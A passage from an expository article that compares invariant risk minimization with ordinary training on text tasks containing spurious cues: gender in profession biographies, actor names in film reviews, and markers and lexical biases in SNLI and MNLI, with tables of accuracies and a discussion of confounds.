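| Average of all ten pairs | 43.35 | 78.78 |

IRM had the higher average on every pair, but for DJs and paralegals its standard deviation over three runs was 14.1 points, more than twice its lead. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM still did slightly worse than guessing.

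The link between gender and profession is real, but the noise, the environments and the complete reversal in the test are artificial. Grunenwald and colleagues explain that they flipped labels "to make the gender cue competitive", because the vocabulary of a profession predicts it so well. With unlimited data, flips of this kind wouldn't make gender competitive. They left the biographies unchanged, so gender still follows the true profession rather than the flipped label. If the environments are equally large, gender predicts the true profession 89.5% of the time. It predicts the flipped label about 70% of the time, which is still less than the 75% that a perfect reading of the profession would achieve.

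ERM's failure probably has more to do with how well the model can tell professions apart. As in their other experiments, the model is a single linear layer on a fixed language model. If that layer can't reliably tell an attorney's biography from a paralegal's, gender helps predict the profession even when all the labels are correct, as the inserted word did with the book reviews. IRM's average lead was 43.9 points for similar professions and 26.9 for dissimilar ones, which fits this explanation. The pattern doesn't always hold, since the lead was larger for DJs and nurses than for chiropractors and nurses, a pair the language model represents as more similar.

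The flips could still have made ERM's failure worse if the model memorized them. The training environments can contain as few as 1,000 biographies each, which isn't many for a layer with 768 weights. Repeating the experiment with clean labels would show how much of the failure depends on the noise, but Grunenwald and colleagues report no such run. In their single run on a task with six professions, ERM scored 70.6% despite the reversed gender cue, which suggests that gender matters much less when the text separates the professions well.

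### Actor names in film reviews

IRM's advantage almost vanished in another experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues, where the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In 5% of the reviews in the dataset, ActorCorr, an actor's name was replaced with Morgan Freeman's or Adam Sandler's. In one training environment, Freeman's name always appeared in positive reviews and Sandler's in negative ones, and in the other this held in 85% of cases. The description of the experiment mentions no label flips.

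The test contained each review in three versions: unaltered, with the name that fits its sentiment, and with the name that contradicts it. The last two columns differ only in λ, the weight of the IRM penalty.

| Test reviews | ERM (%) | IRM, λ = 10 (%) | IRM, λ = 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three versions | 73.9 | 74.5 | 70.4 |
| Unaltered | 75.9 | – | 71.6 |
| Fitting name | 87.0 | – | 72.6 |
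| Contradicting name | 57.4 | – | 67.1 |

On the whole test, IRM's best result is 0.6 points above ERM, which is within the variation between runs, but the two models use the names very differently. With λ = 100, IRM beats ERM by almost ten points on reviews with contradicting names and trails it by a larger margin on reviews with fitting names. The biographies in the previous test all contradicted the gender cue, so ERM had no examples with a fitting cue to offset its errors. Part of the difference between the two experiments' results therefore comes from the choice of test examples.

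With the strong penalty, IRM also reversed the effect of Sandler's name on positive reviews instead of removing it. The model scored about five points higher on positive reviews containing the name than on unaltered ones. On negative reviews, the misleading name still lowered the score by almost 15 points. Grunenwald and colleagues suspect that the language model already associates the two names with sentiment to different degrees, so one penalty weight can't suit both.

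With the names in 25% of the training reviews, ERM's accuracy on the whole test set fell to 71.7%, and IRM's best result was 72.8%. IRM helped a little more when the cue was more common, but its lead was still about one point.

### From toy sentences to real ones

In an earlier study, *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov tested IRM on natural language inference, moving in steps from artificial to natural data. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second.

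Their first task was a miniature Colored MNIST. Each "sentence" was a single letter, a or b, and the first sentence in a pair implied the second if their letters were the same. They flipped a quarter of the training labels and then added another letter that matched the resulting label 80% or 90% of the time. In the test data, the labels were clean and the added letter was always misleading. ERM scored 0% and IRM scored 100%.

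They then moved to SNLI, a large set of real sentence pairs, and to BERT, a pretrained language model that they trained further on the task. They left the labels unchanged and added an artificial marker to each pair. The marker agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the marker was always misleading, ERM scored 79.2% and IRM 83.5%, while a model trained without markers scored 88.9%. IRM recovered less than half of the accuracy that ERM lost. The sentences predicted the label about 90% of the time and the marker only 80%, so ERM could predict most labels without depending much on the marker.

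The final experiments used biases that were already in the data. In SNLI, a "not" in the second sentence often goes with the label "contradiction". IRM scored 65.1% on examples that went against such patterns, compared with 62.6% for ERM, but it was six points worse than ERM on examples that fitted them. In MNLI, a similar dataset, when the two sentences share many words, the first often implies the second. On examples that went against this pattern, IRM led by only 1.5 points, and its scores had a standard deviation of almost four points across runs. On two separate test sets designed to expose reliance on such patterns, IRM did no better than ERM or did worse.

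Dranker and colleagues found that IRM needs a strong, common bias and a large training set. With less data, some IRM runs collapsed and scored near chance even in training. The need for a common bias fits the ActorCorr result, where the names appeared in only one review in twenty.

Dranker and colleagues also found that annotators agreed much less often on the SNLI examples that went against the bias than on the others. They suggest that these examples are inherently harder, which would limit how well any method can score on them.

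Ordinary labeling errors could contribute to this too, even if they are random. Suppose there are two classes, a simple pattern predicts the true label 90% of the time, and 5% of the recorded labels are wrong. The pattern then disagrees with the recorded label in 14% of examples. About a third of those examples are mislabeled, compared with fewer than 1% of the examples where the pattern and the label agree. The highest possible accuracy on Colored MNIST can be calculated from how the dataset is constructed. In a natural dataset, nobody knows how many of the examples that seem to contradict a bias are mislabeled, so a low score on them may be due to the labels as much as to the model.
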